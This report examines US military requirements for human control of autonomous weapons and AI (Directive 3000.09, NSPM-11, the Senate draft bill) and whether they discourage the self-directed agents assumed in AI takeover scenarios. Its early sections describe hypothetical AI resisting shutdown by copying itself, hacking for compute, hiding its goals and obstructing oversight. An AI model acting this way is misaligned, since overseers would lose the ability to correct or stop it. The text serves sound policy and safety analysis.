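# Military requirements for human control and the demand for self-directed AI agents

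## What do armed forces mean by human control, and what do AI takeover scenarios assume?

Human control of military AI means the rules, procedures and technical devices that armed forces use to keep people in charge of weapons and software that can act on their own. An AI takeover scenario describes how AI systems could gain lasting power against the will of the people responsible for them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a standard statement of the worry. Many of these scenarios assume that somebody builds AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) that direct themselves and resist shutdown. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are large, demanding buyers, and they say they want AI they can monitor, audit and switch off. If they mean it, and developers build what they ask for, their demand might discourage the development of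 the kind of agent these scenarios assume.

That idea is hard to assess in large part because "autonomy", a word both soldiers and AI researchers use, covers at least three separate properties.

### Three properties under one word

A system can act without supervision, choose its own goals, or resist correction, and it can have one of these properties without the others.

Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, can attack without supervision. From the early 1990s Israel's Harpy could detect enemy radar transmitters and destroy them. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, it arguably met the technical definition of an autonomous weapon used today by the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Russia's V2U, in use since February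 2025, can reportedly find, choose and hit a target with no operator involved. But people decided beforehand what kind of target these weapons should hit, and the weapons don't resist correction. A crew may be unable to call a munition back if it has lost its radio link, but a buyer can at least require a communication channel in the contract.

A software agent on a long task is a different case. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith gives a week-long coding project as an example of the work that developers want AI to take on. The agent would work unsupervised for most of the week and would have to decide for itself which part to write first, what to test, and when to abandon an approach. These subgoals stay within the task. If the agent instead broke into other people's computers to get more processing power, it would have adopted a subgoal beyond its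 instructions, which would make it a self-directed agent.

The line is blurry because instructions always leave gaps. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) borrow a scale from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it interprets them with common sense, and under intention-based control, it works out what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it does what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy regards literal obedience as unsafe and full delegation as a loss of control, so a useful agent falls somewhere in between, and its developers accept less predictability in exchange for better judgment.

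A hypothetical coding agent might find a plan to switch it off before its project is complete, and copy itself to another server to continue the work. The goal its users gave it would be reason enough to do this, even if it had no special attachment to survival, because it cannot complete the project if it is not running. Uuk and colleagues concentrate on cases like this because people can recover more easily from a system that behaves erratically than from one that works against their attempts to fix it. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively evade cleanup. Carlsmith also mentions a much milder case, suggested by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, in which a robot police officer pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys human instructions. The robot could injure an innocent person, but the people in charge could still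 tell it to let go.

### In, on and out of the loop

When armed forces talk about autonomy, they mostly mean acting without supervision. They usually describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding, deciding on and striking a target. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three positions. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, a category that includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target a person has picked. With a human on the loop, the weapon can pick its own targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, once someone has activated the weapon, it selects and engages targets without further action by an operator.

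These definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, but the phrase "human in the loop" does not. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which CSIS published before the directive's latest revision in 2023, pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

The definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. A crude homing weapon can be fully autonomous while a far more capable drone is semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service explains the directive's phrase "human judgment over the use of force" as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. This does not require manual control, so a commander who picks the area and the hour may be exercising judgment without approving any single strike.

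Some cases are hard to place in these categories. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search for and attack the tanks one by one, as members of a group that an operator selected.

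The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science, criticized ranking machines by "levels of autonomy" in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It argued that such scales focus attention on the computer rather than on how computer and operator share the work, and wrongly suggest that a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission. A drone might take off and navigate without help but still need a person's approval to fire. The board used "autonomy" to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, FAS's short account of the study, quotes its assurance that the word does not mean "computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action". By that definition, a machine that chose its own goals would be malfunctioning rather than more autonomous.

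Users may also permit a weapon to do less than it can. The American defence company Anduril makes the Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission by themselves, and has marketed them with an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to strike, which puts a human in the loop. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target after losing contact, but operators largely flew them by hand until the final dive. Whether a weapon acts on its own therefore depends partly on what Just Security calls "the choice to let it do so". Commanders can change that choice without changing the hardware, and outsiders may struggle to find out what they chose. A 2021 United Nations report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, being used against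 retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

All of these terms concern weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyberspace capabilities or systems that are not weapons. According to Just Security, it also has no clear place for "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for a style of command in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. Such agents resemble the ones in takeover scenarios much more than any munition does.

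### What a takeover would require

Carlsmith's 2021 argument concerns systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or military strategy. They engage in agentic planning, using a model of the world to choose and carry out plans that serve an objective. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their model of the world is good enough to predict the effects of, for example, having more computing power or stopping people who tried to turn them off. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised the figure to more than 10 per cent. Both are personal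 estimates that Carlsmith describes as rough.

The argument linking planning to danger is called instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any objective, so a strategically aware planner with a faulty objective will by default have an incentive to gain power and keep it. OpenAI produced a small illustration when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to seize the blocks and ramps. In the wider world, the equivalents would be money, computing power and control of infrastructure. An agent might also mislead people about its goals, make backup copies of itself, or obstruct attempts to monitor it, retrain it or shut it down.

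A takeover therefore requires an agent to combine ability with concealment, persistence and access to resources over long periods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, judged that the systems of February 2026 could not do this. It also found that the length of tasks agents could handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

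Task length also matters because an agent with ten minutes to finish some code may have no time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. Carlsmith's later essay therefore makes an adequate time horizon a condition for AI "going rogue", meaning that the agent's motivations must extend far enough into the future for it to acquire power and use it. Many tasks that people want from AI are too short for that, but a task such as helping a company grow over five years may be long enough.

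Even then the agent would need an incentive. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries will depend on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure. An employer can influence any of these. Carlsmith calls shaping an AI's goals "motivation control" and shaping the options open to it "option control", and observes that good conduct among humans usually depends on a mixture of the two. Monitoring, audit trails and off switches are mostly option control.

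According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, severe loss of control requires capability, a propensity to use it against human control, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The relevant features of the environment are how critical the connected systems are, which channels the AI can use to affect the world, and which actions it has permission to take. A military network could rank high on all three. The report distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control without any resistance from the AI.

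### The argument and its rivals

The argument under examination has three links:

1. Armed forces and intelligence agencies require control over the AI they buy. They want controllability (the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action), auditability (the ability to reconstruct afterwards what it did and why) and an off switch that their own operators hold.
2. Systems that meet this requirement lack the dispositions that a takeover needs.
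3. The demand shapes what developers build, including what they build for everyone else.

In 2012, the Defense Science Board listed operators' lack of trust that unmanned systems would work as intended among the obstacles to their wider use. One can cite this to support the idea that military buyers insist on control, since troops are slow to adopt systems they cannot rely on.

The claim about dispositions is harder to defend, because the requirement describes what operators can do to a system, not what the system itself is disposed to do. A defender would have to argue, roughly, that an agent that hid its actions or avoided shutdown would fail the buyer's tests, so developers would train the tendency out. Carlsmith does expect training to select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe.

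Demand influences design because buyers' requirements determine which kinds of system developers build and improve. Carlsmith allows that the dangers of agentic planning and strategic awareness might also push developers towards other kinds of AI, though not every actor will be equally cautious.

The opposing claim is that operational pressure erodes the requirement for human control. Speed matters in combat, jamming can cut the operator's link, secrecy keeps outsiders from checking, and a rival may take fewer precautions. On this view, armed forces sincerely ask for control but give it up when it hinders operations. Carlsmith lists military goals among those that call for agentic planning, and quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that customers ultimately want AI that acts. Branwen's example is that they would prefer a drone that kills Osama bin Laden on sight to one that reports where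 he was an hour ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states more generally that organisations deploying AI may skimp on safeguards, such as limits on permissions and access, when these are costly or slow to develop.

A third position is that shutdown resistance arises from training, without anyone ordering it. If so, a buyer could insist on control, even in wartime, and still receive a system that resists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two ways AI might come to undermine control: somebody designs it to do so, or technical faults produce unintended behaviour. The 2026 edition treats the unintended route as the more common concern. Laboratory tests have already produced simple cases of models disabling simulated oversight. Training can go wrong in ordinary ways. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place,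 and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Carlsmith adds that planning and strategic awareness could emerge in a system whose designers were not aiming for them and might be unable to detect them. Markets can also produce unwanted properties. In Carlsmith's example, if people pay well for tables and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would have paid just as much for one that did not burn.

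## What do US rules require, and are they getting weaker?

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. Because it is an internal policy, not a law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite it.

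By December 2026 the written requirements for human control were largely intact, and the White House had extended one of them, controllability, far beyond weapons. Most of the weakening has been in how officials check that systems meet the requirements. The White House has withdrawn an earlier set of pre-deployment reviews, and the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut its operational test office's budget by two-thirds.

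### What the directive requires of a weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on a weapon's operating environment. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government said the level could also vary between functions of the same weapon. For example, a drone might navigate unattended but need a person to approve each missile it fires.

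This flexibility makes the phrase hard to enforce. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Two officials could disagree about whether the same weapon complied. Other parts of the directive are easier to test.

A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, a drone sent to destroy a radar in a particular valley within half an hour may not extend the search by itself if it has found nothing when the time runs out. This rule comes closer than any other in the directive to ruling out the conduct in takeover scenarios, where an agent continues its task after people would have wanted it to stop. But it only covers limits that a commander has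 set and that the weapon can recognise.

The directive also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can understand, audit and explain. This mostly concerns the weapon's design. The directive doesn't explicitly require a record of why a weapon chose each target, although the test office can order data collection after the first round of operational tests.

The US rules on switching a weapon off do not always specify who or what must do it. The controls must include "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions", which gives the task to the operator. AI in weapons must also follow five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable AI must have a way to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended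 behavior", but this could be done by the operator, a distant commander or an automatic cut-out.

The directive also doesn't require every weapon to have a switch that works in the middle of an attack. It has a separate category, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, for weapons with a human on the loop, and that category would have little point if every autonomous weapon had to belong to it. Other autonomous weapons can apparently comply if operators can deactivate them before launch and they break off the attack when they reach their limits, though under a strict reading, the governable principle might require more.

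Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", or behavior nobody designed. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms. Any change to the system after the first operational tests leads to new tests of its critical safety features. An AI system that resisted modification would fail the reprogramming test if it showed that resistance during testing.

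The directive allows some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. Possible causes of failure include coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, and no buyer could eliminate all of them.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

Many people, including some who work at the Pentagon, believe that the directive requires the US military to keep a human in the loop. In June 2026 an official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

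The 2023 text contains no such requirement. It sets out how senior officials can approve fully autonomous weapons, so it does not ban them. The Congressional Research Service also states that US policy does not prohibit these weapons. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

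The official may have been describing current practice. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports of US forces deploying a fully autonomous weapon for attack, although the Pentagon had not denied doing so. Projects such as Whiplash, which aims to produce autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually lead to such a deployment. If a human is in the loop today, that is largely because commanders and officials prefer it, and they could change this practice without changing the directive.

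The written US rules require weapons to stay within a commander's intentions, which is a weaker requirement than waiting for a person's approval. This difference matters for the argument that military buyers will select against uncontrollable AI.

### One weapon through two reviews

A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on how it reviews any particular weapon, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition to hunt mobile missile launchers. An officer marks a search area and sets a time limit. The munition then finds and strikes a launcher without further approval, because the Army expects jamming to cut the radio link.

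Because the munition is autonomous and designed to attack, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. But Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which, according to Breaking Defense, includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. The Army could therefore build and fly an experimental version before the first review.

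Three people conduct the first review: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. They would have to decide whether marking an area and setting a time limit amounts to an appropriate level of human judgment. They would also check that the munition stops or gets new instructions when it reaches its time limit or the edge of its area. Since it will probably have no radio link, it would have to abort on its own, perhaps by crashing into open ground.

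The reviewers must also verify that the munition's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to anything else nearby. This could be the hardest part of the design, because a missile launcher can look much like a heavy lorry. The Army would also need protection against tampering and hacking, a preliminary legal review, and plans for following the AI principles and for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures such as decoys.

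For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research, and the Army has to show results instead of plans. Trials must have shown that trained operators can exercise judgment with the finished munition, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Army also needs a full legal review and a way to detect changes in the environment, the data or how troops use the munition that could make it fail. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and the Pentagon's AI office advises the reviewers. Putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, so the Army can't avoid this review by calling the munition a prototype.

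The approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If the Army later wanted to use the munition against supply trucks in a city, the munition would have to pass both reviews again because the targets and surroundings would be different. It would also have to pass them again if its algorithm became "substantially" different from the approved one. How demanding that rule is for AI that engineers update every few weeks depends on what officials consider substantial.

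### Exemptions and the waiver

If an operator had to select each launcher before the munition struck it, the munition would be semi-autonomous and could skip both senior reviews. This exemption applies to weapons with no mode in which they are *meant* to act autonomously, so a munition whose software could pick its own targets might still qualify if the Army didn't intend it to do so. The office buying the weapon documents its own conclusion that no senior review is necessary, once before development and once before fielding. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

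The directive also exempts three kinds of fully autonomous weapons. The first defends bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to handle one at a time. The second protects uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Operators supervise both kinds, which may select and engage only equipment, not people. The third uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming a drone's radio.

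Exempt weapons still have to meet the design and testing rules. The exemptions are narrow, and most cover situations in which a mistake would destroy an object rather than kill someone. However, a defensive system could kill people if it mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile.

The waiver is broader. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. The waiver applies only to the reviews, so the rules on human judgment, breaking off an attack and deactivation remain in force. But in a war, waivers could remove much of the scrutiny of whether weapons follow those rules.

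Congress has added some scrutiny. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2024 fiscal year requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The 2025 law requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of every waiver. These disclosures go to Congress, so they may do little to inform the public, but legislators now have a right to information that they lacked when the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023.

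### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and systems that are not weapons. These exclusions matter more for takeover scenarios than the exemptions do. An AI agent that writes code, manages supplies, analyses intelligence or drafts a battle plan is not a weapon system under any ordinary reading. An agent that breaks into enemy networks might be one, but it would fall under the cyber exclusion. A small armed drone must therefore satisfy rules that do not apply to an agent with access to a whole command's data.

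The 2020 principles refer to the Pentagon's AI capabilities in general, so in theory even an agent that schedules aircraft maintenance should be governable. But the directive's testing requirements do not apply to such an agent, and the directive does not require a senior official to approve it.

Software that helps choose targets is a harder case. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT could help troops identify likely targets in the war in Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials should treat software as a weapon system in its own right when it combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security similarly argues that autonomy may increasingly lie in the network connecting weapons rather than in any single weapon.

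Adopting that proposal would bring some of the most capable military AI under the directive. It would still leave out most general-purpose agents that resemble those in takeover scenarios, because their work doesn't involve selecting targets.

### "Any lawful use" and NSPM-11

The changes of 2026 began in January, when Pentagon leaders ordered a new contract policy that requires vendors to let the military deploy their AI models for "any lawful use". Since US policy permits autonomous weapons, that phrase can include them. The Arms Control Association reads the order as implying that the Pentagon would also reassess its own earlier restraints. Hegseth's January memorandum on AI adoption called for an "AI-first" fighting force. The contract policy loosened vendors' limits on their products, which led to the dispute with Anthropic, but it did not change any of the directive's requirements.

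On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI by the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. But it also requires them to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as monitoring plus corrective action, and steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

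In Carlsmith's terms, controllability is mostly option control, since it concerns what people can do about a system's behaviour, while steerability is closer to motivation control, since it concerns what the system is trying to achieve. Directive 3000.09 barely addresses steerability beyond requiring that weapons follow a commander's intentions. A buyer who took steerability seriously would want to know why an agent behaved well in tests and whether it would keep doing so elsewhere.

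Both definitions are also vague. Neither mentions shutdown, though corrective action would normally include it, and neither specifies who must be able to take that action. Presumably the agencies must, since the memorandum separately bars companies from keeping the power to disable systems that troops depend on. Neither definition sets thresholds, such as a time limit for correction, so an agency could call an AI system controllable whether its staff could correct it after an hour or only after a week.

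The memorandum does order work that could fill the gap. It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also tells agencies to prioritize research on controllability and steerability, and calls for plans for a national security test range for AI if Congress provides the money.

The memorandum is broader than the directive because it also covers cyber tools, intelligence software and general-purpose agents. It rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on the same subject. Small Wars Journal, which covers military affairs, noted that the new memorandum keeps the old one's language on human accountability but drops its multi-layered reviews before deployment. The White House justified the change by saying that previous administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that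 slowed the adoption of AI.

Responsibility for testing has also changed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the Biden framework sent frontier models for voluntary testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body. Under NSPM-11, the national security agencies test AI themselves and write assurance requirements into their contracts. A contract can bind a company more firmly than a voluntary arrangement, but the agency that judges whether a system is safe enough is now also the one that wants to use it, and it is under instructions to deploy the most advanced models "without delay".

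The privacy group EPIC was harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights and privacy lip service. That criticism concerns what the government does to people with AI. It has less bearing on whether the government can control the AI, and agencies have a stronger interest of their own in keeping that control.

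### A rewrite that nobody outside can read

NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review every year. In 2023 the directive was due for renewal because Pentagon rules came up for revision once a decade, and Horowitz described that year's changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth to object to the haste of the revision. Gallego (2026) feared that it might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. His argument was largely military. If the United States rushes weapons into service, an enemy might manipulate them into killing civilians in an allied country, which might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego asked whether the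 Pentagon had studied this possibility and requested answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) added that the Pentagon had disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

Horowitz was calmer. He told NOTUS that the 2023 version could already accommodate new technology and that the military would want reliable weapons whatever the directive required. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expected any policy on AI to be out of date within six months. Annual reviews are sensible if Rounds is right, but they also give each defense secretary a regular opportunity to remove a rule that has become inconvenient.

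Three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. It may be late, or it may have issued one without releasing it. By law it would have to notify the defence committees of any changes, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. The 2023 version is still the latest public one, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has weakened it.

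Under the president's order, the rewrite must be consistent with the rest of NSPM-11, which requires controllable AI and rigorous testing. But the order doesn't mention the two senior reviews or the rule about breaking off an attack, so the Pentagon could delete all three and still claim to have followed its instructions.

### The Senate's draft

Congress could remove that discretion by writing the rules into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorization bill, which includes a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more detail about the equipment and records a system needs.

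Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene in or terminate what it is doing, and take manual control through fail-safes. Systems would also have to supply monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The directive does not explicitly require such records. Investigators could use them to work out why a weapon hit a school bus instead of a missile launcher, so this requirement would improve auditability more than any other in the 2026 texts.

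The draft's rules on intervention could also be stricter than the directive's, depending on how officials interpret them. The Army's hypothetical munition has no radio link once it reaches its search area, so nobody could take manual control of it. It might comply if an automatic abort counted as a method of termination. Otherwise, the draft would rule out many of the weapons that armed forces most want where jamming is heavy.

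The draft would require the Pentagon to set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A record of near misses would be particularly useful for detecting an AI system that occasionally failed to follow instructions, because an isolated incident is easy to dismiss as a glitch. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, in a separate bill, to stop the military using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft would not do so.

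These provisions come largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its supporters apparently think strict control is compatible with rapid adoption. NOTUS pointed out that the draft does not explain what human judgment would look like in an attack.

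None of this was law in early December. The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. On 3 December lawmakers were still considering what to put in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). It is uncertain whether the committee's rules on autonomy will stay in the final version, which the House and the president must also accept.

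### Less money for testing, more speed in buying

The Senate draft relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons function as expected against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

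Under the directive, the office already sets standards for realistic trials, approves the test plans for major programmes, judges whether the results are good enough, and decides what data to collect once a weapon is in service. These jobs take specialists, and AI makes them harder because software that changes often has to be retested often. If the cut goes through, it will be hard to follow the rule that every significant change leads to new tests. The cut would weaken control in practice more than any other development of 2026, without relaxing any requirement.

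Congress may not have agreed to it. The defence spending bill for the year to September 2027 was still a draft on 15 November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared a version for its members to amend.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has been reorganising itself to buy and use autonomous systems faster. By July, Hegseth had created a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed services' scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. A November memorandum sought to shorten the long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons may already be exempt from the directive's senior reviews, since an operator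 supervises them and they defend a base or a ship against equipment.

The new command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page plan, dated 30 November, that Vincent obtained. Under the plan, the Pentagon would send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The planners want the command to have some of the powers of a separate armed service, including powers over acquisition, and were to discuss these with Congress by the end of December. According to the plan, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

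A single command could support human control by giving all the services the same training and doctrine for autonomous weapons, and the Senate committee's own proposal for a robotics command includes those duties. But an organisation tends to pursue the goals by which its superiors judge it. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying things that cost more than the weapons used against them. It does not mention testing or human judgment, so the pressure to take those seriously will have to come from the directive, Congress or the troops who use the weapons.

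## Why would armed forces refuse AI they cannot stop?

Armed forces have practical reasons to refuse a weapon they cannot stop, whatever the written rules require. It might kill their own troops, widen a war that their government wants to contain, or end up serving the enemy. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, calls the preference for keeping a human on the loop "more than a normative one". According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), AI's enthusiasts and sceptics both want people to control unmanned weapons and military command systems, but they have no clear, shared idea of how.

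US decisions about earlier weapons support part of this case. Commanders restricted an automated missile system after it killed allied aircrew, and the Navy retired a missile that searched for and attacked ships by itself. But poor sensors, cost and the attitudes of the armed services also help to explain why the US has given up or held back such weapons.

### Preserving command authority

An armed force turns one person's decision into coordinated action by thousands of others. If a commander orders a unit to hold a bridge, other units make plans that depend on it staying there. A self-directed agent that decided mid-battle to do something else could wreck those plans, even if its idea was good.

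Paul Scharre interviewed Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in the mid-2010s for *Army of None*. Tousley said that commanders would never deploy an autonomous system unless they trusted it to carry out the mission as they expected. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that good controls help armed forces adopt AI faster, because commanders will hesitate to use a system in a fight if they cannot set limits on its actions.

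Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was one of the Pentagon's strongest advocates of military robots. He did not object to a munition that chooses among targets in an area, because people decide beforehand what kinds of target it may hit. But he could not foresee the US launching a weapon with general AI that made all its own decisions, and he thought the real danger was a system that could rewrite its own code. He acknowledged that the US might have to reconsider if an adversary gained an advantage from such weapons.

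Commanders must exercise much of this control before a battle. Petraeus and Flanagan, in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, expect machines to carry out more and more missions faster than people can follow. According to Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype*, the two want commanders to program boundaries, time limits and abort conditions, and to plan for lost communications. National Defense University's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* argues that people at every level of command must also be able to redirect or end an AI system's actions once they are under way.

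In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) expects armed forces to have good incentives to make sure that AI obeys only genuine orders, and to limit how much of the force a single compromised system can reach. Both measures protect the commander's power. Torges expects commanders to be more resistant to checks on their own orders, such as requiring a second person's consent or letting subordinates refuse illegal commands. Military demand therefore favours AI that obeys whoever is in charge. That works against an AI system with aims of its own, but does little to stop a commander from using an obedient robot force to stage a coup.

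### Avoiding fire on one's own side

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an insider's account. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned in 1992 that the Army was relying too heavily on the system's automation.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it to, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot worked in lower, more crowded skies, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to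 manage each interception by hand.

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew shot it down. Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people time to recheck the target.

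On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order caused them to fire immediately. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted location, and the interceptors locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

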